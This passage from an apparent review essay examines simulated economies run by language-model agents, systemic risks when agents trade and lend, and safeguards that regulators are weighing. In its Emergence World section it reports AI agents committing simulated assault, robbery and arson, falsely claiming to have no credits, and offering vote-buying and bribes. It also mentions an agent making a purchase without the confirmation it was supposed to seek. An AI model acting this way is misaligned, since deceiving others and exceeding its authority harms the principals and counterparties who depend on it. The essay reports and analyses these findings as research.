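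The crowding model suggests that having several makers helps only to the extent that their models respond to crowding differently. Suppose the 1,000 agents are split equally among five companies' models, and the agents using each model all switch providers within a ten-point range of crowding. The overall steepness is 2 if the five ranges sit side by side between 25% and 75%, but 10 if they coincide, the same as if all the agents used one model.

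Agents with different strategies can still act alike when prices fall. Zigrand and colleagues give the example of traders with varied strategies who all have to sell when their measured risk exceeds a limit. A fall in prices pushes some of them over the limit, and their sales lower prices further, which pushes more traders over. The same could happen to agents if their principals all gave them the same sensible instruction, such as to sell any token that has lost a tenth of its value. Setting different limits would not necessarily prevent this. If one agent sells after a 5% fall, the next after 6% and the next after 7%, each sale may lower the price enough to trigger the next one.

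## Whole economies run by language models

A setback for one firm can affect many others in an economy. If it sells less, it may pay lower wages, so its workers spend less and other firms lose sales. Researchers have four main ways to model these chains of effects, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose that restaurants in a town want 200 − 10w hours of work a day at an hourly wage of w dollars, and that waiters offer 10w hours. Then more tourists arrive, and the restaurants want 300 − 10w hours.

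An economist can solve for equilibrium, the wage at which the supply of labor matches demand. That wage was $10 before the tourists came and is now $15. This approach can show where incentives lead and under exactly which conditions, as the token models did. But it doesn't describe how the town reaches the new wage, or whether it does. The standard versions also represent all households by a few typical ones, so they can barely represent chains of default.

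An agent-based model instead gives each restaurant a fixed rule, such as raising its wage by 2% in any week when it is short of waiters. The wage then takes about 21 weeks to reach $15. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, explains that such models build an economy from the bottom up out of varied households and firms. They can include queues, bankruptcies and debts between agents. Their weakness is that a programmer has to invent the rules, and the results depend on that choice. If the raise were 0.2% a week, the wage would take nearly four years to reach $15.

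Programs can also learn their own rules from rewards. The AI Economist (Zheng et al., 2022) trained simulated workers together with the government that taxed them. Training can uncover strategies that no programmer thought of, including loopholes like those that parasites found in Baum's experiments. However, the behaviour depends on the chosen reward, and a restaurant trained for 100,000 simulated weeks may act quite differently from a new one.

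Finally, a language model can read a description of the restaurant's week and decide what wage to pay. It needs no formula or practice, it can respond to events nobody planned for, and it is the same kind of program that companies now use as agents. But its training text included a lot of economics. If it raises the wage, it could be pursuing the restaurant's interests, following a hint in its prompt, or repeating what textbooks say restaurants do.

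### A simulated town in Nepal

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) modelled Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* They placed 100 language-model agents among 762 businesses. Agents could work shifts, buy food, pay one another, keep notes and talk, and some owned businesses whose prices they could change. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks (336 hours). Regmi and colleagues accepted 91 of the 98 runs they started, with 2.44 million decisions in total.

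Money can enter or leave the town only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. The totals matched in all 41,328 recorded hours, so the researchers could trace where any new money went.

Their main comparison was between runs with 0.5 tourists arriving per hour and runs with six. They call this twelvefold difference a shock, although these were separate runs with steady arrival rates. The amounts are in Nepalese rupees:

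| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items that changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | No significant change |

More businesses made sales and each took in more, but almost none of the gain reached workers. Wages rose 3%, which could easily be chance, while their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%.

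The residents' spending hardly changed either. Revenue minus tourist spending was about 202,000 rupees with few tourists and 203,000 with many. Although tourists spent a million rupees more, residents apparently bought only about 1,600 rupees' worth more from the town's businesses.

In another set of runs, the government gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents after the first day. When the runs ended 311 hours later, those agents still had 96.7% of the money. They spent about 200 rupees more each than the other agents, or 4% of the grant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Regmi and colleagues contrast this with people, who typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The human estimates generally cover months, though, and these agents had 13 days.

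### Velocity and the spread of a shock

Economists describe how fast money circulates by its velocity, the number of times an average unit is spent in a given period:

V = total spending / amount of money

If a town has $1,000 and its residents spend $3,000 in a month, V is 3 per month. The same dollar might pay a waiter, then a grocer and then a farmer. In Pokhara, agents that received no grant spent about 1,900 rupees each in 13 days, while the median agent had about 24,000. At that rate, the median agent would need more than five months to spend its savings.

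When agents don't spend what they receive, a shock stops with them. Suppose that businesses pass on a share w of any additional revenue to workers, who spend a share m of their additional income at local businesses. An extra dollar from a tourist then leads to wm dollars of further spending, which leads to (wm)² dollars more, and so on. In total, spending rises by

1/(1 − wm)

With w = 0.6 and m = 0.8, this comes to $1.92. In Pokhara, w was about 0.007 in the tourist comparison and m was about 0.04 after the grant. An extra million rupees from tourists would therefore lead to less than 300 rupees of further spending through wages.

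Saving limits the spread of losses as well as gains. If the tourists left, the agents could live on their savings and other businesses would hardly be affected, unless the agents also had large debts to pay. Unspent money did more harm in the scrip systems described earlier, where hoarding left other agents without tokens.

### What else could explain the result

The town's design made much of this likely. Menu prices stayed the same unless an owner changed them, and owners used the pricing tool only about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 tool calls. Regmi and colleagues did not separate the effect of agents neglecting the tool from the effect of prices staying fixed by default. They also point out that nothing in the simulation automatically links higher sales to wages. If a restaurant can serve many more tourists without hiring anyone, its owner has little reason to pay more. A simple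 test would be to remind owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but the researchers haven't tried this.

The grant may also have gone unspent simply because agents that could already afford their meals had little else to buy. The only purchasing tool that Regmi and colleagues name is for food.

Replacing Qwen with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared, and each outcome moved in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs. Median wealth fell by 23%. But failures of economic tools also more than doubled, so the two models may have differed in their skill with the tools as much as in their attitude to money.

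Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. However, the comparison had only six pairs of runs, and the test Regmi and colleagues used can give a significant result with so few only if all six move in the same direction. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect.

### How time changed the conclusion about wealth

Regmi and colleagues also compared each agent's wealth at the start and end of a run. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order from richest to poorest had not changed at all:

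| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank correlation | Agents that moved to another fifth of the wealth ranking | Share owned by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 57.7% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 54.1% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 51.2% |

After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking looks almost fixed. This is partly because wages in that time came to only about 2,600 rupees per agent, roughly a tenth of the median agent's wealth, so poor agents could not have overtaken rich ones so quickly. A random reshuffle would move 80% of agents to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, and far fewer moved even in the longest run.

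Every 12-week run had more movement than every two-week run, which is good evidence that the length of a simulation affects its results. In the only 26-week run, inequality fell until about week ten and then levelled off, but another run could settle at a different level.

### Familiar patterns and where they come from

Most builders of simulated economies want them to resemble real ones. In *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), language models play up to 1,000 households, as well as firms, a government and a central bank, for 180 simulated months. The simulation reproduced several well-known economic patterns, and did so again with other random seeds and with a newer model. However, the prompts and rules contain many of the same patterns:

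| Pattern | What the designers built in |
|---|---|
| Households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer (Engel's law) | The prompt tells households to do this |
| Inflation is higher when unemployment is lower (the Phillips curve) | The prompt suggests that firms raise wages when unemployment is low, and raise prices when goods are scarce |
| Demand for food responds little to its price | Households have fixed needs for essential goods |
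| Factories cluster away from homes | The prompt tells the model that places new buildings to do this |

Feng and colleagues write that the layout emerged without additional prompts, but the planner's standard prompt already included instructions for most of it. The agents could have ignored these instructions, so the patterns were not inevitable, but they are still poor evidence that language models have human preferences. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because every run uses the same instructions.

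A pattern can also come from a simulation's accounting rules. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) rebuilt EconAgent, a 2024 simulation known for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. Output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many agents work. If each worker produces $10 of goods and ten of them stop working, output falls by $100 whatever their reasons. When Itkin had agents decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation between unemployment and output was −0.998, stronger than the −0.918 originally reported for EconAgent.

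EconAgent's Phillips curve did depend on the agents' decisions, because it appeared only if they worked more when prices rose. But it was sensitive to the prompt. Itkin fitted a simple formula to a DeepSeek model's decisions and used the formula to run the economy. When the prompt asked the model to reason first, the correlation between unemployment and inflation was about −0.7. Without reasoning, it was −0.43 when the prompt described inflation plainly and +0.04 when the description was more dramatic. *Shachi* (2025) reports that several other models reproduced both patterns in the same economy, yet one produced consistently higher unemployment and another much faster growth. Two economies can therefore fit the same curves but differ in unemployment and growth, which matter more to the people living in them.

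The later *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) includes a more informative test, in which 30 simulated households can eat at a pizza restaurant and post about it online. Sales rose with the number of posts, but by less and less as attention grew, probably because crowds put people off. This matches a pattern in real data, and it appeared with all four models tested, in ten runs each.

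The households' prompts included "stress levels" for things like hunger, tiredness and crowding, which fixed formulas calculated from their past experiences. When Hashimoto and colleagues gave the models the raw experiences instead, the bend in the curve was no longer statistically significant for any model. They conclude that stress levels are a good way to connect different parts of a simulation. The result also shows that the models did not produce the pattern without the designers' formulas.

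*Aivilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports realistic price movements in a public simulation with human-guided agents. Extreme changes were more common than a bell curve would predict, and calm and turbulent periods each tended to last. A formula sets the simulation's prices in response to trades. In a separate test, Itkin found that the same simulated traders produced either ordinary or extreme price changes, depending only on how strongly each trade moved the price. The realism in Aivilization could therefore owe as much to its pricing formula as to its agents.

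It is harder to rule out that a model is simply repeating economics from its training text. Researchers can disguise the setting, as Anand and colleagues did in their mutual fund experiment. They could also build an economy in which the textbook answer is wrong. For example, if higher wages attracted no extra workers, a model that responded to its circumstances would soon stop raising wages.

### Emergence World

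Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes a simulation of five towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days in real time. The prompt identifies the agents as AI agents, so they are not playing people. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. All five had the same roles, rules and starting conditions.

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), agents need ComputeCredits to survive. Each agent starts with three and has to spend them to recharge its energy, which drains constantly. If its energy reaches zero, it dies. To earn more credits, agents regularly present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits to one another or steal them. Agents therefore don't have to sell anything, but their income depends on other agents' approval.

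| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |

Economic failure and violence did not always occur together. The GPT agents committed almost no crimes but died because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. The Gemini agents committed assault, robbery and arson for 15 days, and all survived. The Grok and mixed towns had both economic failure and violence, but the published results don't establish how much the violence contributed to the deaths. Agents could also die by vote, and one in the mixed town cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

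The prompt probably encouraged some of the violence. It required agents to maintain their "Influence" and listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, though it also warned that physical violence was a crime. One role required an agent to stir up conflict, including through physical confrontations. Agents in all five towns had these instructions, so the instructions don't explain the differences between models, but because of them the crime figures can't reliably show how often agents would break rules elsewhere.

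Fortune (2026) called the Claude town largely stable and democratic, with no crime. But its agents also told the most confirmed lies about money. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and said it had none left, although the ledger showed that it still had some. A lender would care more about these lies than about physical violence. Promises of payment were unreliable too. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but Akkil and colleagues found only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes across all the towns.

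Other economic measures are harder to interpret. The mixed town had the highest inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, where 0 means everyone has the same amount. But this figure covers only the three survivors, and with three agents the coefficient can't exceed 0.67. Akkil and colleagues also report a "velocity" of 4.44 for the mixed town and 0.81 for the Claude town, which they define as the average number of credits each agent gave to other agents per day. This leaves out spending on energy and doesn't divide by the number of credits in existence, so it isn't comparable with the velocity of money described above.

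Each row of the table comes from one run. Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" and found that the general outcome was consistent while the numbers varied. If "several" means three, an outcome that occurred in every run could still have a true frequency of only about 44%. The models were also cheaper ones that newer versions have since replaced. Emergence AI says the results are not causal claims about the models, and they are best read as examples of what can go wrong.

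### When a simulation counts as evidence about real agents

A simulated economy should meet several conditions before anyone uses it to predict how deployed agents will behave:

- Its accounts balance, so that no result depends on money that a bug created.
- The result disappears when random choices replace the agents' decisions.
- The result survives when researchers remove any instruction that describes it, and when they change the wording or the setting.
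- There are enough separate runs, and they last long enough.
- The agents have the same models, tools, instructions and goals as the deployed ones.
- The simulation correctly predicts something about real agents that its designers did not already know.

The Pokhara study easily meets the accounting condition and has more runs than most. It would need an experiment with flexible prices to show that the agents' choices caused the result. None of the simulations in this section meets the last condition. Anthropic's repeated runs of Project Swap came closer because they started from real people's preferences, but they didn't test credit.

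The condition about goals may be the hardest to meet. The Pokhara agents played townspeople, who own their wages and can do what they like with a gift. A company's purchasing agent has no income of its own. If it saves $5,000 on a contract, the money belongs to the company, and the company's managers decide what to do with it.

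## Spread to the human economy and ways to contain it

If a company owns whatever its purchasing agent saves, it also has to bear what the agent loses. Failures among agents can therefore reach people. How badly depends on permeability, the degree to which events in the agent economy and in the human economy affect each other. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify agent economies by their permeability and by whether anybody planned them. Cases from earlier sections fit all four combinations:

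| | Permeable | Largely sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Project Deal, where agents sold people's real belongings | Emergence World, where credits bought nothing outside the simulation |
| Unplanned | Agents that pay one another from their principals' ordinary accounts | Votes that agents traded for access to puzzles in Zhang and Shang's closed worlds |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the agent economy to be unplanned and permeable unless somebody intervenes. Companies are deploying agents for their own reasons, and common standards let agents from different companies work together. The agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money, so a completely sealed economy would be useless. No company can change this alone. If one confines its agents to a separate market while its competitors' agents trade anywhere, it loses business and the wider economy remains about as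 exposed as before.

The argument for permeability is convincing. *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments* (Shaffer, 2025) reports that some of the largest payment companies have already introduced payments by agents, which connects those agents directly to ordinary money.

Coordination might not be so difficult. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, points out that a few banks, card networks and exchanges handle most payments. A regulator could give orders to those firms without persuading millions of principals. Companies might also create barriers unintentionally. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns of "walled gardens" as AI companies and payment systems each develop their own protocols. Breeden wants authorities to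 prevent this fragmentation, while Tomašev and colleagues see partitions between markets as a possible safeguard. Both views are reasonable, because a barrier that stops losses from spreading also stops some useful trade.

The prediction that the agent economy will be vast has not yet come true. In June 2026, Breeden said that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, and that people still made the purchases themselves.

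### How losses reach people

Instability among agents reaches the human economy most directly through the principal's bank account. An agent that can write one $30 IOU can write 1,000 in an afternoon, and a law firm whose agent did so would owe $30,000 and might struggle to pay its staff. In a smaller example from Denton, a journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. If the principal can't pay, the loss passes to its creditors, some of whom may never have used an agent.

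Tokens that agents can exchange for money also link the agent economy to the human one. People who own the tokens lose money when the tokens fall in value. A rush to exchange them can also hurt people who own none, because the issuer has to withdraw its reserves from a bank or sell its investments, possibly at low prices, to pay out dollars.

Shared suppliers can spread a failure between companies that have never traded with or lent to each other. If thousands of companies use the same model, one bad update can stop all their agents at once. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists dependence on a few suppliers among four main AI-related weaknesses of the financial system. In a crisis among agents, those rushing to finish promised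 work could also bid up the price of computing for people who rent it for other purposes.

Some companies also rely on agents for work that their staff used to do. The FSB describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary quotes. Its staff used to take one to three days to answer each request, and an AI system now drafts the answer in about 45 seconds. If the system failed, an insurer could go back to slower answers only if it had kept the staff to write them.

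Agents that manage people's savings could cause an ordinary bank run without any tokens or IOUs. Silicon Valley Bank's liquid assets were about 7.5% of its deposits. If agents had managed 8% of those deposits and all withdrawn them in response to the same rumour, they could have used up the bank's liquid assets within minutes.

Hadfield and Koh describe a less visible route, through prices. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each misjudge the value of a service by up to $5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the agents' average estimate is typically off by about nine cents. If the agents all use a model that overvalues the service by $5, their demand can raise the price for everyone, including people who do their own shopping.

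### A separate currency during a run

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could have their own currency, with controls and perhaps human oversight wherever agents exchange it for ordinary money. This would partly separate fast trading among agents from the rest of the economy.

Suppose a platform has issued 100,000 credits that agents use to pay one another, and it redeems each one for $1. It has $40,000 in the bank and has lent $70,000 to companies that will repay it in 30 days. It can pay everyone once the loans are repaid, but if it sells the loans today, it gets only $35,000.

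A false rumour now spreads that the companies won't repay, and all the agents at once ask for dollars. Without a limit, the platform empties its bank account, sells the loans and pays for 75,000 credits. Holders of the other 25,000 get nothing. The bank loses a $40,000 deposit within minutes, and the hurried sale may lower the price of similar loans that other people own.

If the platform exchanges at most 1,000 credits a day, it pays out $30,000 over 30 days. It then has $10,000 in the bank and collects $70,000 from the borrowers, more than enough to exchange the remaining 70,000 credits. The bank loses only $1,000 a day, and nobody has to sell loans cheaply. The limit therefore protects people who hold no credits, but it can hurt credit holders. For example, a law firm with 2,000 credits and wages due on Friday may not get its dollars in time.

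The law firm therefore has a reason to ask for dollars before it needs them, and this can start a rush. Suppose agents normally exchange 800 credits a day, and one day a scare brings in 1,000 extra requests. New requests now have to wait, so agents that will need dollars tomorrow ask today. This makes the queue longer, and others ask even earlier. Let L be the daily limit, n the normal daily demand and B the number of extra requests. The queue contains the extra requests plus everything that agents will need during the wait, so the wait W, in days, is

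W = (B + nW)/L

which gives

W = B/(L − n)

With these numbers, the wait W is five days, although the extra requests alone would have taken one day to clear. A limit of 900 credits would raise the wait to ten days, and with a limit of 800 the queue would never clear. A stricter limit slows the drain on the bank but makes a rush easier to start.

The only concern so far is delay. An agent that can't wait might sell its credits to another agent for 90 cents each. Every holder could then profit by asking the platform for a full dollar, even if it didn't need dollars immediately. If they all asked, the queue would be 100 days long.

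The platform could instead impose the limit only in an emergency, such as when its cash falls below $20,000. Agents could then exchange credits freely in normal times, but only the first 20,000 credits could be exchanged before the limit took effect. An agent that expected others to exchange their credits should try to do so first, even if it knew that the loans were sound.

Auctioning the daily $1,000 would remove the queue. An agent in a hurry could offer 1.1 credits for each dollar, and nobody would profit by waiting for a better official price. But at that price a credit would be worth about 91 cents, and a company that had counted its credits as cash would lose 9% of their value. A floating price reduces the incentive to rush that a fixed price with a limit creates, but it passes losses on to people immediately.

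Agents could also get around the controls by buying computing with credits and reselling it for dollars. If they lose 10% on the resale, this is worthwhile whenever credits trade below 90 cents, at least until sellers of computing refuse credits or raise their prices in credits. Effective controls would therefore have to cover goods that agents can easily resell.

### Other safeguards

The other main proposals address different failures:

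| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on borrowing and spending | Excessive debts and expensive mistakes | Agents can't spend more in an emergency | Splitting payments or debts among accounts |
| Trading halts | Price spirals too fast for people to check | Agents may miss payments due during the halt | Trading elsewhere |
| Registered identities | Defaults under new names and Sybil identities | Less privacy and a barrier for small traders | Renting somebody else's registration |
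| Clearing houses | Chains of default | Members share large losses | Keeping IOUs private |
| Emergency lender | Runs on borrowers that can pay in the end | Borrowers may take more risks | Hiding losses to get a loan |
| Liability of principals | Careless use of agents | Discourages some useful agents | Using a company with few assets |

Who can impose these safeguards depends on where agents trade. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that accept common rules, and agents on the open internet. A company can easily limit its own agents' debts, but on the open internet it would depend on public infrastructure and cooperation from others.

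**Limits on borrowing and spending.** Denton suggests capping the value or number of payments from accounts that agents control, or restricting what the agents can buy. A cap of $500 per account does little if an operator can open 100 accounts, so the cap needs to cover all of a principal's agents together. Spending limits can also make runs worse. The agent with ten IOUs in the earlier example could survive a run if it had $160 and could rent computing for $16 a job. With a spending limit of $100, it could do only six of the ten jobs.

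Some payments could require a person's approval, but approving even a small share of payments can take a lot of work. If agents make a million payments a day and 1% need a 30-second approval, people have to spend about 83 hours a day approving payments. Breeden considers it unrealistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), proposes separating the agent's decision from the payment. A language model would decide what to buy, and ordinary software with fixed rules would check its authority and transfer the money. This could stop an agent from making a payment its principal had not allowed, but it would not stop a run, because each withdrawal in a run can be properly authorised.

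Breeden raises the possibility of "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are working on simulations to find which design features make agents herd. The simulations could also test these safeguards.

A halt helps only if it lasts long enough for something useful to happen. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers enough time to return to the market. A pause that short wouldn't help an agent that needs all night to do promised work cheaply, but a halt until morning would let it finish all ten jobs for $100. A halt that starts automatically at a known price can also encourage agents to sell just before the price reaches that level, for the same reason that an emergency limit on exchanging credits can.

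Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning of what could spill over from agents into the human economy. Prices soon recovered, which weakens it as evidence. A brief fall in prices does lasting harm mainly when it causes something the recovery doesn't undo, such as a bankruptcy or a forced sale.

**Registered identities.** Tomašev and colleagues describe digital credentials that an agent could use to prove its record. A marketplace would sign a statement that the agent had completed a job, and a later customer could check the signature. The customer would still have to trust the marketplace, which could sign statements about jobs that never happened. Regulators might go further and ban trade with unregistered agents. Systems that check that each account belongs to a different person, for example by scanning irises, would make it harder to collect free tokens under many names,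 but somebody could still pay strangers $20 each to register.

A clearing house can keep one default from causing another, but it can also strain agents by demanding more collateral in a crisis. If it raises its requirement from the usual $100 to $200 for every $1,000 owed, an agent with debts of $10,000 has to find another $1,000 that day, just when lenders are most cautious. Setting higher requirements in calm periods would avoid this but leave more money idle.

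In the separate-currency example, an emergency lender could lend the platform $60,000 against its $70,000 of loans. The platform could then pay for every credit immediately and repay the lender a month later. But if the rumour was true and the companies repaid only $40,000, the lender would lose $20,000. The lender therefore needs reliable information about the loans before the run is over. It also needs dollars, because the platform can create unlimited credits but these won't help when every holder wants to get rid of them.

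**Liability of principals.** Making principals pay their agents' debts gives them a reason to be careful, but it is also the most direct way for losses to reach people. Denton mentions that developers could instead be liable for faulty systems, or platforms for the agents they host. Either rule would protect small principals but concentrate the losses. If a fault in one model cost 10,000 principals $500 each, its developer would owe $5 million. If the developer went bankrupt, every company that relied on the model could lose its agents.

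Denton also proposes cutting dangerous agents off from the payment system, a more drastic measure. Cryptocurrency would offer only a partial escape, because agents would still need exchanges to turn it into ordinary money. But agents that pay one another with IOUs for work may not need a bank, card network or exchange for a long time. Cutting off an agent that owes money would also make it default, and its creditors might then default too.

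### What authorities have said

Authorities have generally described agents as a growing risk rather than a present emergency. In April 2026, the Bank of England reported that financial firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly. Its Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Davidovic and Tourpe, writing that month, also considered the use of agents in payments to be at an early stage and left policy recommendations for later.

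The Bank's position changed in June. *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (Seers) reports that the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden then said in a speech that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones might be needed. The UK Treasury also plans to consult on how payment regulation should apply to agents. But Breeden's most immediate concern was cyber attacks, and the speech did not discuss agents that lend to one another. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published a week later, also emphasised cyber attacks and operational failures in its summary of AI risks.

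The FSB's June 2026 draft set out 12 practices for financial firms, on matters such as human oversight and dependence on suppliers. It found little evidence that firms were using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. The final version, published on 15 October, was stricter about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that it asks firms to specify clearly when an agent must seek human approval and to supervise riskier uses more closely. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding.

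Existing rules still apply to the companies that handle agents' money. Banks, card networks and exchanges have to identify their customers and watch for money laundering, whether a person or a program starts the payment. The UK government also has powers to bring suppliers critical to the financial system under supervision. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the government had not used those powers by April, but expected to choose the first suppliers by the end of the year.

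### Whether new rules are needed

The case for relying on existing law is strongest when one agent breaks one promise that its principal authorised, because ordinary agency law can make the principal responsible. In its June draft, the FSB also favoured "technology-neutral" approaches to AI risk, which don't depend on the kind of technology a firm uses. A practical advantage is that a firm can't avoid its duties by using a new kind of program.

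Existing law is harder to apply when it is unclear what the principal authorised. The journalist's agent, for example, had access to a means of payment but did not ask for confirmation as it was supposed to. Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, objected that the FSB's draft treated human oversight as a matter of internal control and left out customers' payment rights when an agent acts without permission. Deciding who pays for one unauthorised purchase also does little to stop many agents from making the same mistake at once.

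Controls can also block useful trade. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that firms that don't adopt AI may become less competitive and worse at detecting cyber threats. But supervision doesn't always remove the benefits of AI. The FSB's draft describes a bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting fraud. The agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20%, even though people reviewed and approved every new rule. Human review is practical here because one rule can cover millions of payments. Approving each payment would be far more expensive and could rule out very small trades.

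Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards in place early, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person has time to intervene. But an early rule may be wrong. The FSB's June draft advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and the final version dropped that advice four months later. A binding law would probably have been harder to correct. Denton recommends controls that authorities can relax if the dangers prove exaggerated.

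Limits on exchanging tokens for money are easier to relax than to introduce after agents have built up large balances. Announcing a new limit at that point gives every holder a reason to exchange its tokens before the limit takes effect.
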